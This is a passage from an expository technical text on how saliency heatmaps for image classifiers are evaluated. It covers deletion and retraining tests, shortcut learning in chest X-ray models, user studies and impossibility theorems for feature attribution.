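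A failed test is also open to dispute, because a heatmap can barely change even when the backward calculation behind it has changed a great deal. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a distribution over paths from the output to the pixels and measures the distance between two such distributions. When the researchers randomised a network step by step, this distance separated the trained network's calculation from the randomised ones even where the heatmaps looked alike. The distance helps diagnose the method, but a doctor who has only the heatmap still can't tell the trained network from a randomised one.

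### Deleting and inserting pixels

Removal tests leave the network alone and change the image. In a deletion test, a program ranks the pixels from hottest to coolest, blanks them in that order, and records the classifier's probability p for its original answer as it goes. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

deletion score = ∫₀¹ p(image with the hottest fraction t blanked) dt

A low score on a deletion test is good, because it means the probability fell sharply once the hottest pixels were removed. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the hottest pixels first, so a high score is good.

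Suppose an image has four equal regions, and one heatmap ranks them A, B, C, D while another ranks them in the reverse order. The classifier gives these probabilities:

| Regions blanked so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Starting with D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the first heatmap's deletion score is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.275, where 0.5 is the average of the first and last probabilities. The second heatmap scores 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.725, so the first is much better. The first heatmap's insertion score is 0.725, because restoring A, B, C and D in turn produces the same images as blanking D, C, B and A, in reverse order.

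The test uses only the order in which a heatmap ranks the pixels, and sometimes different orders score equally well. In the picture with two ladybugs, a map that puts all its heat on the left ladybug and a map that puts all its heat on the right one both get a deletion score of 0.75 and an insertion score of 0.75.

Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, ran into this problem when they searched directly for the best order of removal. The features that destroy a classification fastest when removed were often not the ones that preserve it longest when kept, contrary to what they expected. In some images almost any feature was enough to keep the label, so it was unclear which to keep longest, while in others the label was so fragile that it was unclear which to remove first. Because sufficient and necessary regions can differ, a map can do well on one test and badly on the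 other without containing an error.

When they didn't regularise the masks (by smoothing them, for instance), their search found near-perfect scores. They acknowledge that their method, like others that alter the image, is vulnerable to adversarial effects, in which a small, odd-looking change fools the classifier. An excellent removal score may therefore reflect a weakness of the classifier rather than the location of its evidence.

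### What a blank patch does to a classifier

As with occlusion maps, the classifier's probability may drop because the blanked image looks strange, not because evidence is missing. In 2022, Jain and colleagues showed that blank patches can push a ResNet towards unrelated answers, such as "crossword puzzle" for a picture of an animal, which they called missingness bias. The bias was weaker in vision transformers, because researchers can leave out the tokens for removed patches instead of painting over the patches.

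Comparing each heatmap with a random ranking removes part of the bias, since both images then have the same number of blank pixels. But a random ranking scatters the blank pixels across the image, while a Grad-CAM map groups them in one compact area. These patterns disturb a network in different ways, so the comparison still mixes the effect of removing evidence with the effect of the pattern of blank pixels.

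In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Draw a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the hottest pixels, say 50% of each image, with an average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for other percentages.

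The new network was trained on images with missing pixels, so a fall in accuracy means that those pixels carried information it couldn't get elsewhere. In the original experiments, a network retrained on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed at random still classified more than 60% of the images correctly, which shows how much of a photograph's information is redundant. Gradient saliency, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels, while VarGrad and another variant of SmoothGrad did best. In the later experiment with dogs in bamboo forests, however, VarGrad had one of the two worst matches with the background, so a method that does well on one test can do badly on another.

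ROAR, however, measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the old network relied on. Suppose huskies always appear on snow and the old network uses only the dog. A faithful map marks the dog, ROAR removes it, and the new network learns to recognise the snow. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score. A map that marks both the dog and the snow would score much better, although the old network never used the snow.

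The shape of the holes can also reveal the label. If a heatmap traces birds accurately, removing the hottest pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognize the outline. In 2022, Rong and colleagues showed that this leakage affects retraining tests. In an extreme, artificial case, a method that blanked the left half of every cat picture and the right half of every dog picture would allow perfect accuracy, whatever the remaining pixels contained. Rong and colleagues proposed filling each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, so that the hole is hard to detect, and then testing the original network. This also avoids training a new network for every method and percentage of pixels removed.

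### The same test on different networks

The filling matters even more when researchers compare architectures. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested heatmaps on wafer maps from chip factories, which are small pictures showing which chips on a silicon disc are defective. They trained four networks to sort the defects into patterns such as rings and scratches: a ResNet-18 with added attention modules, a DenseNet, an ordinary vision transformer (ViT-Tiny), and Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps its tokens in a grid and mixes them within small windows.

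They drew attention rollout maps for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM maps for the other three networks. As a control, they applied RISE, the random-mask method, to all four. The table shows deletion scores for 198 test images, and lower scores are better. "Zeros" means they replaced removed pixels with the background value.

| Network and its own method | Own method, zeros | Own method, blur | RISE, zeros |
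|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

(A separate comparison in the same paper gives Swin-Tiny's score with zeros as 0.440.)

When Jia and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with zeros, attention rollout did about twice as well as any Grad-CAM map. Over three training runs and 594 images per network, it had the best score for eight of the nine classes. When they blurred the removed pixels instead, its advantage disappeared and ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM came first. They prefer zeros for wafers because zero already means "no chip here" and a blurred cluster of defects may still look like one. That is a good reason for this dataset, but it wouldn't apply to a brain scan or a photograph of a dog. In the earlier comparison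 by Elisha and colleagues, the trends stayed the same with blur or noise, but the wafer results show that this isn't always the case.

Part of the gap between the methods comes from resolution. The images are 64 pixels wide, and Swin-Tiny's last stage reduces them to 2 × 2 cells, so its Grad-CAM map contains four numbers. A standard ResNet-18 or DenseNet shrinks images by the same factor. Attention rollout uses 256 patches. Low resolution would also help explain why ResNet-18's Grad-CAM maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for every class, and why their rank correlation with the defects averaged 0.037, compared with 0.318 for rollout. Jia and colleagues note that resolution and access to the network's own attention vary together in their comparison, so it can't fully separate their effects.

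Deletion scores for different networks aren't directly comparable either. A network that starts at a probability of 0.6 has less area under its curve than one that starts at 0.99, even if both maps rank the pixels equally well. That is a less likely explanation here, since all four networks score about the same in the RISE column. However, RISE has an advantage in the deletion test because it ranks pixels by masking the image with zeros, which is also how the test checks the ranking.

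For wafers without a defect pattern, DenseNet's deletion score was 0.873, far worse than for any other class. The network's answer presumably depends on the absence of defects, which blanking out parts of the image can't test. A scan labelled "no tumour" would pose the same problem.

Most of the results reversed on a second dataset, which contains photographs of industrial objects. Jia and colleagues used one training run of each network for this dataset and describe the study as exploratory. Grad-CAM beat RISE on all three networks that used it (0.413 against 0.886 for ResNet-18), and attention rollout had the worst deletion score of the four networks' own methods, at 0.770. Yet rollout overlapped best with the defects that people had outlined, so a factory that chose its method by looking at the maps would probably have picked it. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends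 on the combination of network, heatmap method and filling, and they recommend publishing the removal procedure along with the heatmaps.

### Removing a cue inside the network

A deletion test covers pixels before the network processes them, while Grad-CAM scores cells near the end. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured what happens to a cue in between. They ran the same network on an image with the cue and on a matching image without it. At one layer, they took the cells over the cue's original position and replaced their values with those from the run without the cue. Then they let the network finish and calculated how much of the cue's effect was gone:

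withdrawability = (logit with cue − logit after replacement) / (logit with cue − logit without cue)

Suppose the logit is 6 with the cue and 2 without it. If replacing the cells at an early layer lowers the logit to 3, the replacement undoes (6 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 75% of the cue's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 5.8, it undoes 5%, and the remaining 95% reaches the output through other cells.

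Wang and Lu used bird photographs and street scenes. In the bird photographs, the cue was the land or water background. In the street scenes, it was the background or an object that often appears near a car. They kept only pairs of images in which removing the cue lowered the logit. They call the point after which withdrawability stays low "lock-in", and found it in 86% to 93% of the pairs. The table gives the median depth of lock-in as a share of the network's total depth.

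| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Street scenes | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The transformer locked in slightly earlier than the convolutional network on both datasets, but the difference was small compared with the variation between images. For ResNet-50 on the bird dataset, the middle half of the pairs locked in between 0.54 and 0.69. In about 80% to 89% of all pairs, the cue's trace spread beyond its original position before withdrawability dropped sharply.

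These results suggest that the earlier example of the snout and the collar isn't unusual, though they don't evaluate any heatmap method. By the last layers, the cells over a cue often no longer control its effect, so a map with an exact score for every cell may still show little heat over the cue.

### When two methods disagree about one decision

Heatmap methods often disagree about which region mattered, which limits how much comparing them can help when the correct answer is unknown. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad compared methods including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and occlusion on a single ResNet-50. They measured overlap as the area two highlighted regions share, divided by the area they cover together. For Grad-CAM and LIME on everyday photographs, the overlap was often below 0.4, and it was similarly low for other pairs.

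An overlap of one third would result if each method highlighted a quarter of the image and half of each region fell inside the other, because the regions would share 12.5% of the image and together cover 37.5%. Two quarters placed at random would share 6.25% on average, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.14. So the methods probably agree more than they would by chance, but a doctor who switched from one to the other could easily end up looking at a different part of the scan.

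Low overlap doesn't prove either map is wrong, because the methods measure different things. Occlusion and Shapley values, for instance, gave different but correct scores for the two ladybugs. But some of the disagreement is noise. Somani and Prasad note that a new random seed or a small change to the input can shift LIME and SHAP maps.

Somani and Prasad treat agreement between methods as a sign of stability, not correctness. Even as a sign of stability, agreement needs careful interpretation because related methods share faults. In the experiments with disconnected photographs, Grad-CAM and three of its variants all highlighted the decoy, so anyone who relied on their agreement would have confidently chosen the wrong region.

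The researchers also combined several maps into one, giving more weight to maps that were confident and close to the consensus. The combined map matched the outlines of objects better than any single method on two datasets, with an overlap of 0.77 for birds and 0.78 for everyday photographs. On underwater scenes it scored 0.55, below Grad-CAM++ at 0.74. Comparing maps with whole objects suits the researchers' purpose of tracing objects automatically, but it measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

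Even a stable, widely shared map can be tampered with, since researchers have shown that they can alter a heatmap without changing the classifier's predictions.

If Grad-CAM marks the left of a scan and LIME marks the right, the doctor can test both areas by replacing them with healthy-looking tissue, first separately and then together, and checking when the label changes. This doesn't require deciding which method is better in general. If the label changes only when both areas are replaced, either area alone was enough to keep it, as in the example of the two ladybugs.

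## What happens when people use heatmaps to check a classifier?

Chest X-ray classifiers are a good test case because researchers have found that several of them used shortcuts, and have described how they discovered this. Heatmaps helped in some of these cases, but the decisive evidence mostly came from new test images or changes to the data.

### Which hospital took the X-ray?

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on X-rays from two American hospitals, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it. A network trained on both hospitals' X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those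 hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%). If we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the mixture, about 73% of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. In those cases, recognising the hospital is enough to rank the pair correctly. Ranking the X-rays only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

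A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. To find out whether pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 on the two hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. This comparison gives strong evidence of a shortcut without using a heatmap.

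Heatmaps suggested how a network could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. The researchers drew class activation maps of 7 × 7 cells for this network. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells each gave a probability of at least 95% that an NIH X-ray came from NIH. A metal token in the corner of some images stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average heat. Technicians place the token there to mark the patient's left or right side.

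The token was a useful discovery, but the maps came from the network that identified hospitals, so they don't show that a pneumonia network used the token. Zech and colleagues took the many confident cells as a sign that most parts of an X-ray carry traces of its origin, such as image compression. That is plausible, but some of those cells may have been detecting the same token, because cells in a deep network can respond to distant pixels.

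The researchers found another shortcut by looking through the images themselves. A network classified 6,254 Mount Sinai X-rays as inpatient or emergency without an error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, so even a classifier built for one hospital could have used the department as a cue.

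### COVID-19 X-rays without the lungs

Early in the pandemic, many papers reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what was left. These classifiers performed similarly to those trained on whole X-rays. They concluded that the networks were learning patterns in the datasets that were unrelated to the disease.

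Like the remove-and-retrain test, this experiment used new networks trained on altered images. It shows that the data contained a shortcut good enough to use in place of the lungs. A network trained on whole X-rays could still have relied on the lungs, so finding out required examining such networks too.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did this by training networks the same way as the earlier papers. The networks' accuracy fell by half on X-rays from an outside source, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three researchers worked. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that accuracy was high on familiar sources but poor on new ones.

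A drop in accuracy shows that something is wrong, but not what. To identify the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, generative networks that transform X-rays, and manual image edits. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that some of the saliency maps highlighted medically relevant areas. Someone who saw only those maps might have approved the classifier. Editing an image is a more direct test because it changes one feature and shows whether the score changes.

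Testing on outside data can also fail to reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues warn that good results at a new hospital don't prove that a classifier relies on signs of the disease, since the shortcut may work there too. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A classifier that detects the tube could do well at every hospital that treats its patients, but miss untreated patients in an emergency room. A heatmap that is hottest over the tube could warn of this shortcut when tests on outside data would not.

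Other shortcuts, like the compression traces in the product-review photographs, have no particular location for a heatmap to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested whether networks designed to pick up one kind of cue each could separate COVID-19 X-rays from others. It found that sharpness and contrast distinguished the COVID-19 X-rays in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but it found neither shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

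### Does the heat fall on the disease?

Researchers usually evaluate medical heatmaps by comparing them with lesions that radiologists have outlined. In one version, the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its hottest pixel lies inside the outline. Other versions measure how much of the heat falls inside the outline or how much the highlighted region overlaps the lesion.

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten findings in chest X-rays. The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports that every method located the findings less accurately than the radiologists did. The researchers suspected that this was partly due to low resolution, because maps of 14 × 14 cells covered X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell covered a square roughly 143 pixels wide, which could easily be larger than a small lesion.

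Arun and colleagues had raised similar doubts in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), which a journal published in 2021. This and related work found that several methods failed tests of localisation, robustness and repeatability, according to Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*

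Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison with radiologists for two networks trained on NIH X-rays, the convolutional network DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The table shows how often the hottest pixel of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked region. For 520 of the Stanford findings, other radiologists had also marked the most representative point.

| X-rays | Findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Radiologists |
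|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 | – |
| Stanford, all findings | 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 | – |
| Stanford, findings with a second reading | 520 | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 | – |

These numbers measure how well the maps agree with a doctor, which is a form of plausibility. A map could score well even if it were drawn without running the classifier, and a faithful map of a classifier that used only the metal token would score zero. DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps hit the target for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at NIH, but for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is an especially easy target because it is large and nearly always in the same place, so the 96.4% is weaker evidence of what the network used than it seems.

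A low score is also ambiguous. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes networks that classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly. But the hottest Grad-CAM pixel was on the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases, and less than 6% of the heat was inside its outline. The networks may have used something other than the tumour, or Grad-CAM may have put the heat in the wrong place. The paper says its results don't show whether features outside the tumour contributed.

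*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) compares heatmaps with the recorded eye movements of five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. Such a map could help direct a trainee's attention, but a classifier may rely on different regions from the ones a doctor looks at.

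### Why recent benchmarks rank Grad-CAM differently

In *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) tested Grad-CAM on five networks that classify CT scans for lung cancer. His evaluation combined overlap with tumours, the effect of altering the image, and the consistency of the explanations. Grad-CAM highlighted tumours well for most of the four convolutional networks but was much less faithful for the vision transformer, which he attributes to the way attention mixes distant parts of the image. The poor results for ViT-B/16, also a vision transformer, on chest X-rays are consistent with this finding.

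*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a workshop paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues from the same year, seems to contradict this. It compared 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets. Grad-CAM ranked first for a vision transformer but fourth for a ResNet-50, where it did especially badly on CT images. SmoothGrad ranked first for the ResNet-50 but last for the transformer.

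Part of the conflict comes from the word "localization". Kowsar and colleagues use it for a kind of insertion test that starts from a blurred image and doesn't compare the map with an outlined lesion. Their ranking also includes stability under small changes to the image. It covers only images that the network classified correctly, so it can't show whether a heatmap helps detect mistakes.

There are also reasons to doubt the exact ranks. Two of the six measures are supposed to track confidence and correctness separately, but the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives identical values for both in many of its tables, so one measure appears to count twice. According to the supplement, the ResNet-50 also put nearly all the images in one class on two of the medical datasets. The general conclusion that rankings depend on the network and the images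 is safer, since it agrees with the wafer experiments.

### Can a heatmap warn of a wrong diagnosis?

A hospital might hope to use heatmaps as an alarm. If the heat lies outside the chest, the software could warn the doctor not to trust the result. Chapagai and colleagues tested an automatic version of this idea on 25,554 X-rays from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. Their measure compares the heat inside the chest with the area of the chest:

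enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, enrichment is 1.5. If the heat is spread evenly, enrichment is 1.

Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong, so there were plenty of false alarms to test on. The table shows the probability that a correct finding by DenseNet-121 had a higher value than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Confidence here is the distance between the network's score for a finding and its threshold for reporting it.

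| Hospital | Grad-CAM enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence was only a modest guide, but it was better than enrichment at every hospital. For the vision transformer, enrichment was close to chance at every hospital, even when the researchers calculated it from LIME or SHAP maps.

They also tested whether adding enrichment improved on confidence alone. They fitted an alarm that combined the two on half of the NIH test patients, then tested it on the remaining NIH patients and at the other hospitals. Adding enrichment never raised the probability in the table by a meaningful amount, and the researchers could rule out a gain above 0.011. In Hanoi it lowered DenseNet-121's result by 0.023. At NIH, findings with more heat in the chest had been slightly more likely to be wrong, so the alarm was fitted to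 flag them, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right.

Much of this reversal probably occurred because the network reported a different mix of diseases at each hospital. For a single disease, enrichment was usually close to chance at both NIH and Hanoi. But the reversal still matters in practice, because a hospital wouldn't know its own mix of diseases and errors in advance.

The failure makes sense for a network like DenseNet-121, where the full map before the ReLU adds up to the class score apart from a constant. A confident false positive needs strong evidence somewhere in the image, and normal chest structures can supply it just as a lesion can. The map then looks as sensible as it would for a correct diagnosis.

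However, enrichment is a crude summary. It treats heat on the wrong lung the same as heat on the lesion, while a radiologist would notice much more than whether the heat is in the chest. The study had no human readers, so it provides evidence against this kind of automatic alarm but doesn't show what a doctor could do with the same maps.

### Can people predict the mistakes?

In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues showed people visualisations from two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, and asked which network seemed more reliable. People rated VGG-16, the more accurate network, as slightly more reliable when they saw guided backpropagation maps and clearly more reliable when they saw Guided Grad-CAM maps. The researchers concluded that the maps can help users trust the better network. But Guided Grad-CAM later failed the weight randomisation test, so people may have been responding partly to how the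 pictures looked.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, ran a larger online experiment with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each person saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps. They then estimated the percentage of images in that class that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and predicted whether it would be right on six further images.

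| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM's advantage was statistically significant except over guided backpropagation in the last column. Satisfaction and trust did not differ detectably between the groups, so people had no sense that some maps helped them more.

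The experiment had no group without maps, so it is hard to say whether any of the maps helped. A ResNet-50 gets roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs right, so someone who always answered "correct" would be wrong about a quarter of the time on typical classes. All three groups were wrong more often than that. The 12 classes may not have been typical, but the 37% result does not prove that people had learned to spot the classifier's mistakes.

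Guided backpropagation scored best on the numerical tests, but a different method helped people most. Guided backpropagation had the best deletion score (0.069, compared with 0.127 for Grad-CAM) and won on four of seven measures. On some measures, better scores were associated with worse estimates. In the LIME group, people made larger errors for classes where the maps had better insertion scores. Developers therefore can't assume that a heatmap method with a better benchmark score will help people understand the classifier better.

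Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Kares and colleagues describe one where heatmaps improved people's predictions for one of three classifiers, and another where people using Grad-CAM did better than chance. They also cite a review in which only about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation or a random one found that explanations increased trust. More trust may not be a benefit if the classifier is wrong.

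A stronger design includes fake maps. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists judged 160 X-rays, first with only the classifier's prediction and then with a heatmap. Ten of the heatmaps were random, and another ten were artificial, made from outlines of the pneumothorax. If random maps change a doctor's answers as much as real ones, the changes don't come from the information in the real maps. With only ten random maps and three radiologists, the study would have difficulty detecting a small effect.

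Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' decisions worse, and explanations did not offset the harm. This agrees with the dog-breed and X-ray studies by Adebayo and colleagues, where maps made some people more doubtful of the classifier, but often not doubtful enough.

### Should clinics show heatmaps?

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods give false hope when a doctor has to decide about an individual patient. The evidence since then mostly supports them. A doctor who sees a red patch over a pale spot doesn't know whether the network used the spot, whether it would have given the same answer without it, or whether the answer is right. On the X-rays from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, the maps for wrong findings usually made as much anatomical sense as the maps for correct ones.

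If heatmaps can't settle these questions, one alternative is to require proof that the classifier works. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts, convened by the cancer organisation ESMO, that considered AI-based biomarkers. The panel classed reliable reference labels, performance and generalisation to new settings as essential, but explainability only as recommended. On this view, doctors can use a tool that has done well in clinical trials without an explanation of every prediction, just as they already use some medicines without fully knowing how they work.

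Innani and colleagues think explanations aren't always necessary but can contribute to trust, especially for new tools and high-stakes decisions. They ask for evidence that an explanation is both faithful, meaning that changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and plausible, meaning that it makes sense to a pathologist.

Heatmaps are easier to justify during development, when they can help developers decide what to test next. If several maps highlight a chest tube, a developer can edit the images to check whether the classifier relies on it, as was done with the planted hospital tags. A misleading map wastes an afternoon of the developer's time, but in the clinic it may lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, and there is rarely time to run the experiment.

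Even developers should test a classifier on reliably labeled X-rays before they look at heatmaps. When Chapagai and colleagues ran DenseNet-121 on X-rays from Stanford with the thresholds they had set at NIH, the share of edema cases it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. It still usually scored X-rays with edema higher than those without, so new thresholds could have recovered many of the missed cases. A heatmap beside each reported finding would not have revealed the problem, because the network reported almost no edema. A small set of reliably labeled X-rays from Stanford would have.

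## Are there limits that no heatmap method can overcome?

Some of the faults described so far are specific to one method and have a known fix. HiResCAM, for example, fixes the problem caused by Grad-CAM's averaging. Other faults would remain no matter how carefully the map was computed. Some of these result from properties that methods such as SHAP were designed to have, and others from describing a decision with a single number per pixel.

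### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that two attractive properties can make a heatmap useless for predicting how a classifier responds to changes near the input. The journal PNAS published the work in 2024. The properties are:

- **Completeness.** As with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. If the baseline is a set of images, the theorem uses their average output.
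- **Linearity.** If the classifier's output is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then each pixel gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole classifier.

SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients if the classifier is smooth enough. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME don't have both.

The problem appears even with one pixel. Suppose its brightness is 0.5 in the image and 0 in the baseline. By completeness, its attribution must be f(0.5) − f(0). The table lists the outputs of four classifiers, each linear between the listed points.

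| Classifier | f(0) | f(0.4) | f(0.5) | f(0.6) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Rising, with a different start | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

The first three classifiers get the same attribution, although slightly brightening the pixel raises the output of one, lowers that of another and leaves the third unchanged. The first and last behave identically between 0.4 and 0.6 but get different attributions. So the output can depend on the pixel even when the attribution is zero.

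Linearity extends this result to whole images. The proof builds a classifier as a sum of one-pixel functions, then changes each function far from the image until its attribution has the desired value. So for any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, some classifier has both.

The theorem assumes that the pixel can vary around its actual value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that range. It also assumes that the class of possible classifiers includes functions that behave as specified near the image and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions, but linear classifiers can't. For linear classifiers, attributions do reveal how the output responds.

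Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the output. Let the specificity be the lowest probability, over all the rising classifiers, that this person answers "rises", and let the sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all the falling ones, of answering "falls". Under these assumptions,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No rule for reading a complete and linear heatmap has a better guarantee than a coin toss, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

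This is a worst-case result, and training doesn't choose networks to defeat heatmaps. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-variable functions, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, they show that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. (The proof also needs a baseline that averages zero, a condition missing from the statement.)

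The 2022 experiments used ten networks trained on each of three image datasets: handwritten digits, clothes and small colour photographs. They tested whether a single pixel's attribution could predict how the output would respond when that pixel changed by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did little better than guessing. The theorem doesn't cover the last three, so it can't be the whole explanation. A single pixel also has very little effect on most image classifiers. The proof extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments tested only single ones, so they are weak evidence about a red patch covering a tenth of a scan.

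These attributions still contain information, and the theorem doesn't show otherwise. Each one in the table correctly gives the drop in output when the pixel turns black, and an occlusion map would give the same number. The mistake is using a comparison with a distant baseline to answer a question about small changes. When pixels interact, even the comparison with the baseline becomes harder to interpret, as with the max(a, b) and min(a, b) classifiers.

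### Putting the question to the classifier

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the classifier on inputs that answer it. To find out whether the output depends on a pixel, for example, one can try n random values within a distance δ of the original and see whether the output changes. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the pixel, and the largest change within that range is at least ε, the probability of noticing it is at least

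1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each try has a 40% chance of success, so five tries find the effect with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may change together. For ten pixels, such as a small part of a watermark, the researchers calculate that it takes about 20,000 runs to find the effect with a probability above 90%.

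Searching through every combination of small changes requires that much computation. Testing one specific change, such as replacing the pale spot with a particular piece of healthy tissue, takes one extra run, but the result applies only to that piece of tissue.

### Checking someone else's explanations

A direct test requires access to the classifier. If a company keeps its tumour detector secret and gives patients only a decision and an explanation, it could invent explanations that make the detector look sensible. A regulator might collect many patients' scans, decisions and explanations to look for contradictions.

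In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how many cases the regulator would need in order to check the company's explanations. They treat an explanation as a simple rule together with the set of inputs where the rule is supposed to match the classifier. For a gradient map, the rule is a linear classifier and the set is a small ball of images around the scan. The regulator can't choose new scans, so it can compare the rule's answers with the company's decisions only when other patients' scans happen to fall inside the ball.

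Let λ be the smallest probability, over all the explanations, that a new scan falls inside the relevant ball. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases the regulator needs to judge the explanations' quality grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With far fewer cases, the regulator will misjudge that quality at least a third of the time for some combination of classifier and explanations. If λ is one in a million, the regulator needs on the order of a million cases.

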